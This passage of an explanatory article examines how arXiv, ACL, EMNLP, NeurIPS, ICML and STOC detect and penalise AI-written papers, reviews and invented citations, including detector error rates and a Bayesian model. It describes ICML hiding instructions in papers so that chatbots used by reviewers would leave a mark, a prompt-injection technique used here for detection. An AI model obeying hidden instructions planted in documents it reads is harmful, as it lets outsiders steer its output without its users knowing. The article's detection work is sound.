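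Both results are correct, because the TV in the bound depends on the length of the text. Detection becomes impossible only if there is no difference to accumulate as the text gets longer. Chatbots are still far from that point in ordinary use. Pangram 4's reported error rates imply a TV of at least 0.996 on its developers' test data, and Kharisma notes that the company found no meaningful link between how recent a model was and how hard it was to detect. The results for imitations of scientists' styles suggest that the difference can shrink considerably when a model imitates a particular author. Rewording machine text also makes it harder to detect.

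Real papers benefit less from length than the calculation suggests. An author's sentences reflect the same habits, so 100 of them provide less evidence than 100 independent ones. The reply also assumes that the whole sample has the same origin. If a chatbot wrote one 150-word paragraph in an 8,000-word paper, the detector has only those 150 words as evidence, and averaging them with the other 7,850 can hide it.

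## Deciding what to do about a suspected paper

In 2026, arXiv and several conferences published rules for how to respond once someone has confirmed a sign of AI use by hand. Some apply to authors who didn't check a model's output, others to anyone who cites a work that doesn't exist, and one to authors who let AI write the paper at all.

### Punishing work that nobody checked

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for submitting unchecked output from a language model. According to 404 Media, the ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references or a chatbot's offer to revise its summary. Authors may still use language models if they disclose it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that a moderator must flag the paper and a section chair must confirm the evidence, and that authors can appeal.

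Dietterich said that after the ban, arXiv would take an author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue had accepted them. ArXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder policy to CERN Courier (2026), in which arXiv asks for peer review first in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically drops the condition after three peer-reviewed papers.

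Leftover chatbot text meets arXiv's standard of proof once someone has checked that it isn't a quotation. An invented reference is less conclusive, because authors sometimes copy one from Google Scholar or another paper without using a chatbot themselves. The ban is for failing to check the paper, so it applies whether or not the rest of the paper is sound. A good paper can contain an invented reference, so Dietterich's claim that with such evidence "we can't trust anything in the paper" is too strong as a judgement of soundness.

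ACL punished a narrower fault, citing works that don't exist, whether a person or a model had caused it. During final checks on papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference, it found over 100 with such citations. Software flagged the doubtful references, and senior committee members confirmed that the works did not exist. The chairs rejected the papers, although they knew that some authors might already have made travel plans. ACL's executive later decided that the papers had to go through the normal resubmission process.

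ACL based its decision on a fact that anyone can check, so it did not have to work out who wrote what. It is easier to argue that the decision was disproportionate. Sakai and colleagues think that a few bad references usually call for a correction, and the affected authors were still preparing their final versions. The chairs, however, consider an invented citation a serious breach of ethics, even if a program produced it.

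EMNLP, another computational linguistics conference, may punish authors more severely. GPTZero, whose software screens every reference for the conference, says that senior committee members will check the references it flags. The conference may then reject a paper with any "unverifiable" reference and bar all its authors from submitting in 2026 and 2027. "Unverifiable" covers more references than "non-existent" would. Naddaf and Quill checked references by hand and still could not settle some cases that involved regional journals in other languages. If the committee applied the wording strictly, an author could be barred for two years for citing a real article that nobody on the committee could find.

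The position paper track at NeurIPS 2026 made it an offence to have AI write the text, even if the authors checked every word.

| Rule | What it punishes | Evidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Submitting unchecked model output | Invented references or leftover chatbot text, confirmed by a section chair | One-year ban |
| ACL 2026 | Citing works that do not exist | Software flag, confirmed by senior committee members | Rejection after acceptance |
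| EMNLP 2026 | Citing works that nobody can verify | Software flag, checked by senior committee members | Possible rejection and two-year exclusion |
| NeurIPS 2026 position papers | Having AI write the text | Mainly Pangram scores | Rejection |

### Limiting submissions without judging them

Every ban takes staff time, because someone has to judge the case and answer any appeal. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, asks whether arXiv really plans to issue bans over thousands of manuscripts a year. He adds that if arXiv pursued only a few cases, careless authors would have little reason to change. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomes the ban, which she thinks is aimed mainly at paper mills.

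Richardson's worry looks justified. ArXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026. If 1% contained an invented reference, close to the rate on GPTZero's NeurIPS list, section chairs would have about 400 cases to confirm from that month. Better software may not help for long. Sigurðsson says the main difficulty is testing and deploying tools, because they soon become outdated as AI improves and users adapt.

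On October 1, arXiv began limiting each author to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. It can apply this limit without proving anything about a particular paper. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions had doubled in two years, and those in September led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Dietterich told Gault (2026) that a small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers, which could delay other people's work by days or weeks.

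Enforcing the limit doesn't require accusing anyone, but it applies regardless of a paper's quality. A researcher who finishes three sound papers in one month has to hold one back, while someone who produces two careless ones a month is unaffected.

### How NeurIPS rejected 178 position papers

A position paper argues for a view about a field, so its wording is harder to separate from its contribution than in a report of an experiment. The track's chairs required authors to write the final paper substantially themselves. Authors could use AI in the research behind the paper, but in the main text only for copy-editing and similar peripheral changes, and they had to declare any use of AI.

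The chairs enforced this with Pangram 3.3.2 (NeurIPS, 2026). The program split each paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flagged those that scored above 0.75. A paper's overall score was the percentage of its windows flagged. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%.

The chairs had not expected so many. The year before, 8.2% of position papers had scored 100%. In the NeurIPS datasets and evaluations track, the share was only 2.1% even in 2026. AI writing had increased in both tracks but was far more common in position papers.

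A paper can score 100% even if AI wrote only part of it, because Pangram may flag a whole 300-word window when a model wrote only some of the text in it. The chairs therefore ran Pangram again with windows of about 100 words, and the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. They also tried 50-word windows, but these missed too much AI-written text. Ten papers that ChatGPT had written averaged only 62%, compared with 91% with 100-word windows.

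They settled on the 100-word windows and combined the scores with other evidence:

| Share of windows flagged | Other circumstances | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None needed | Rejection | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several solo papers | Rejection | 79 |
| At least 50% | The authors declared no AI use or made no declaration | Rejection | 22 |
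| 80% to 90% | None | Rejection unless the authors proved compliance | 123 |

The 178 outright rejections made up 18.4% of submissions, and their authors normally could not appeal. About 62% of submissions had flags on at least half of their windows, but these thresholds let roughly 300 of them through without rejection or a request for evidence.

Some of the "other circumstances" are better evidence than others. An author's other rejection adds little if it also rested on Pangram, because the same writing habits could have caused both. A declaration doesn't depend on Pangram, so a conflict between the declaration and the score is more informative. But this gives authors an awkward incentive to declare some AI use, because those who declared none could lose their paper at a score of 50%, while those who admitted some were safe up to 80%.

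For the other 123 papers, authors had until June 15, 2026 to send a link to an online copy with its version history. They had to identify a version from before they used AI, one from just after the most substantial AI edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substantive content and that a person had checked its changes. The chairs announced this before the deadline, so their account doesn't include how many appeals succeeded.

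The track's published AI rule had no instruction to keep a version history, so some authors may have learned too late that they needed one. The required versions also make no sense for an author who never used AI and so has no "before" and "after". The chairs said they might accept well-motivated equivalents. Git records like those Wolkovich kept of her paper on grafted plants would be a good candidate.

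### What the chairs' tests could show

As a control, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 pre-ChatGPT papers from FAccT 2022, a conference whose papers resemble position papers in style and content. Pangram flagged fewer than half of the windows in each paper.

Even with no errors among 159 papers, the false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3/159, or about 1.9%. If all 969 submissions had been written without AI, that rate would have produced about 18 false accusations. The real rate is probably much lower, judging by larger tests of Pangram on academic text, so NeurIPS probably rejected very few papers written without AI.

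The more likely mistake was rejecting authors who had used AI only in ways the rule allowed. Papers from 2022 can't measure that risk, because nobody had polished them with ChatGPT. The chairs also report the control results only for the standard windows, not for the 100-word windows they used to make their decisions.

They ran a separate experiment on edited text. They took one 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and used GPT-5.5 to test twelve uses of AI:

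- Two were clearly permissible: proofreading and light copy-editing.
- Four were borderline: heavy copy-editing, reorganising an argument, repeated revision by a person and a model, and translation.
- Four broke the rule: writing from a one-sentence plan, changing the claims or reasoning, writing a new passage, and writing one that a person then lightly edited.
- Two were diagnostic: inserting leftover chatbot text, and having AI complete a passage that a person had started.

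Pangram flagged the uses that broke the rule and none of the permissible ones. It also flagged no passage in which AI had written the last 20% or less.

Ten passages per use are too few to rule out a serious error rate. If Pangram wrongly flagged 10% of lightly edited passages, a test of ten would have a 35% chance of producing no flags. When none of the ten is flagged, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate extends up to about 26%. Saha and colleagues found an error rate of 3% for polished reviews, and at that rate a test of ten would produce no flags about three times in four.

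An error on one passage would not get a paper rejected. A 5,000-word paper has about 50 windows of 100 words, and the detector would have to flag at least 40 of them for the paper to score 80%. If false flags occurred independently, even a 26% error rate would almost never produce that many. But errors may cluster in papers whose authors polished every page in the same way. In the worst case, 3% of such papers would have false flags on nearly every window. If half of the 969 submissions had only been polished, that would be about 15 papers.

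Even in this worst case, most of the 178 rejected papers probably broke the rule on wording. The estimate is less reliable for heavier editing, because Pangram flags it far more often and the chairs class some kinds of it as borderline permissible.

The machine-learning conference ICML had stronger evidence when it enforced a ban on AI in peer reviews. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers detected language-model use in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had explicitly agreed to avoid it. The organisers looked for a mark that their hidden instructions told chatbots to leave, and that a person would be very unlikely to write by chance. They did not use general text detectors, and a person verified every case. ICML then rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had written such reviews, regardless of the papers' quality.

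### The chairs' reasons and their critics

The NeurIPS chairs argue that AI-written text is often slick but can depart from what the authors meant. Submitting it makes reviewers do the checking that the authors should have done. Even if the text is good, it is unclear who deserves credit for it. The chairs accept that a careful author might verify every line and use the model only to rephrase their own ideas. But readers can't tell whether an author did this, and the chairs didn't think they could rely on authors' declarations because so many papers appeared to break the rule.

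They also put the burden of proof on authors. In their view, the research community should not have to do the work of making fine distinctions between responsible and irresponsible AI users. This is a reasonable argument for asking heavy users of AI to keep records, but a weaker one for rejecting 178 papers without normally letting their authors show any.

The track had been more careful about individual papers in 2025, when NeurIPS made two independent passes over each paper it rejected without review and was considering a public appeals process. The 2026 announcement mentions declarations and submission patterns as supporting evidence, but doesn't mention a person reading each flagged paper.

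In *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, Jessica thinks the rejections should not have surprised anyone, because the call for papers stated the rule. Some of her readers objected to the whole approach. One compared detection companies to a protection racket, since worried authors have a reason to pay for a check before they submit. Another argued that only a paper's quality should matter, and that conferences received too many submissions even before AI made the problem worse.

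### Why an accurate detector may not be enough

Jessica argues that readers of research mostly care who controlled the ideas, while a detector can only show who chose the words. Her simple model of the problem has three types of author:

- Type A authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing.
- Type B authors leave much of both the thinking and the writing to AI.
- Type C authors have their own ideas but get AI to write everything.

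She treats papers by types A and C as acceptable and papers by type B as unacceptable. Let p_A, p_B and p_C be the shares of papers from each type. Let α be the detector's false positive rate and β its true positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged paper comes from a type B author is:

P(B | flag) = βp_B / (αp_A + βp_B + βp_C)

For Pangram, Jessica takes α to be about 1 in 10,000 and β to be close to 1. The formula then simplifies to:

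P(B | flag) ≈ p_B / (p_B + p_C)

Suppose that 40% of papers come from type A, 40% from type B and 20% from type C. Types B and C both submit AI-written text, so a flagged paper has a two-thirds chance (40/60) of coming from type B, even if the detector is perfect.

A flag has a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 for AI writing but only 3 for type B, because all type B papers get a flag, but so do the type C papers, which make up a third of the rest.

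Whether to reject a flagged paper also depends on the cost of each mistake. Let c_FP be the cost of rejecting an acceptable paper and c_FN the cost of passing an unacceptable one. Rejection has the lower expected cost if:

P(B | flag) > c_FP / (c_FN + c_FP)

If a wrongful rejection is twice as bad as a wrongful pass, the threshold for rejection is 2/3, which is exactly the probability in Jessica's example. If type C's share rises to 25% at the expense of type A, the probability drops to 62%, so the conference should not reject a paper because of the flag alone. The same is true if a wrongful rejection is three times as bad as a wrongful pass, because the threshold is then 75%.

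Combining the two formulas simplifies her rule to rejecting a paper on a flag alone only if p_B/p_C is greater than c_FP/c_FN. If c_FP is twice c_FN, for example, type B papers must outnumber type C papers by more than two to one. Nobody knows the real numbers, and Jessica warns readers not to take hers too seriously. One of her readers added that the costs differ between papers, since some mistaken papers do much more harm than others.

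Polishing makes little difference to the result. If 3% of type A papers were flagged because a chatbot had improved their English, the probability in her example would fall only from 66.7% to 65.4%. The ratio of type B to type C papers matters much more, and a better detector can't reveal it.

More evidence can separate the two types. Suppose a conference questions authors whose papers were flagged, and 80% of type B authors but only 10% of type C authors cannot explain their work (these figures are invented). Among 1,000 submissions in Jessica's example, 320 type B authors and 20 type C authors would fail. An author who failed would have a 94% probability of being type B, well above either threshold.

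The model also explains part of the disagreement about NeurIPS. Type C authors broke the track's rule as written, so Pangram was a fairly suitable way to enforce it. But the outcome of an appeal depended on whether AI had added new ideas and whether a person had checked its work. Some type C authors could have met those criteria, but if their papers were among the 178, they normally could not appeal.

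Jessica also worries that detectors may encourage authors to spend their effort removing dashes and suspicious phrases, which does nothing for the research. If AI writing helps scientists explain ideas clearly or saves them time, discouraging it could slow science down. She still thinks the flood of questionable papers is the bigger problem now. Her model leaves out authors who take their ideas from AI but write the text themselves or otherwise evade detection, because she thinks they are much rarer.

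### From a suspicion to a decision

An editor with one doubtful manuscript can gather more evidence about it than chairs can about each of 969. In the invented paper about identifying birds from recordings, the abstract claimed a 40% reduction in errors, but the table showed about 20%. The editor might also learn that a reference checker can't find two of the paper's references and that Pangram flags 85% of its text.

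The editor should start by recording each sign, with the page, the exact wording and, for software, the version and date. It also helps to note what each sign bears on. The Pangram score is evidence that AI was used, the references may show that nobody checked them, and the wrong percentage bears on whether the paper is sound. Because manuscripts are confidential, the editor should make sure before uploading one that the detection service won't keep a copy. The NeurIPS chairs arranged this with Pangram.

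Next, the editor checks the missing references and the table by hand. Suppose one reference turns out to be a real thesis that the databases lack, the other doesn't exist, and recalculating the table gives 20% again. The editor has now confirmed two faults that don't depend on who wrote the paper. The Pangram score can't be confirmed this way, so the editor should not present it to the authors as proof.

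The editor can then ask for the recordings, the results for each one, the code and, if a rule limits AI writing, earlier drafts. Dated files, emails between co-authors and laboratory notes can be as useful as a formal version history. Missing data are more serious than missing drafts, which prove little because many people save over the same file. If the code and recordings reproduce the table, its numbers are genuine even if a chatbot wrote all the text.

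The request should go to all the authors, not just the one who submitted the paper. ArXiv normally holds co-authors jointly responsible, but only if they agreed to be listed. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that unaffiliated people have listed whole research collaborations as authors without telling them. When a member of a collaboration of thousands posts a paper without clearance, arXiv relies on the collaboration to identify and discipline that person. ArXiv may also suspend that person, but it doesn't suspend the whole collaboration.

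If doubts remain, the editor should question the authors about the research instead of asking whether the paper "sounds like AI". The editor could ask which forests they used to train the program, why it did worse than the standard method in the West forest, and what they took from the cited paper that doesn't exist. An author who had a chatbot write up a real experiment should be able to answer the first question easily. The authors should choose who answers, since the person who ran the experiment may be a junior member of the team. They should also be allowed to reply in writing, because the editor isn't testing their spoken English.

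STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, requires a video of an author explaining the work for every submission, not just suspected ones (*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, 2026). Its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Live questions test understanding better, since an author could read a prepared script on video, but they take far more of the reviewers' time.

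The response should match what the editor has actually shown:

| What the editor has shown | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Only a high detector score or a familiar style | Review the paper normally, and ask for a disclosure if the rules require one |
| One invented reference that supports nothing important | Ask for a correction and check the other references |
| Leftover chatbot text | Ask for a correction and any required disclosure, and read the whole paper more closely |
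| An invented reference that a main claim depends on | Reject the paper, or require other support for the claim and review it again |
| Results for which the authors can produce no data | Stop the review and consider referring the case to their institution |
| AI use that a published rule forbids, shown by drafts or the authors' own account | Apply the penalty in the rule |

Penalties should also be consistent. A reader of Jessica's earlier post quoted an email from AISTATS, a smaller machine-learning conference, about reviewers who had let a language model do their reviewing. The conference lowered the decision on each offender's own paper by one level. Fifteen papers went from a poster presentation to rejection. Under the same rule, a paper chosen for a more prestigious "spotlight" would still have become a poster, so reviewers with the strongest papers risked the least for the same offence.

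Before a rejection becomes final, the authors should see the evidence and have a chance to respond, ideally to someone who did not make the original decision. Suppose the bird paper's authors supply the recordings, explain that the 40% came from the North forest alone, and show that they tested the program on forests that were not in its training data. The editor could then ask them to correct the abstract and methods, remove the invented reference and any claim that relied on it, and disclose any AI use that the journal's rules cover.
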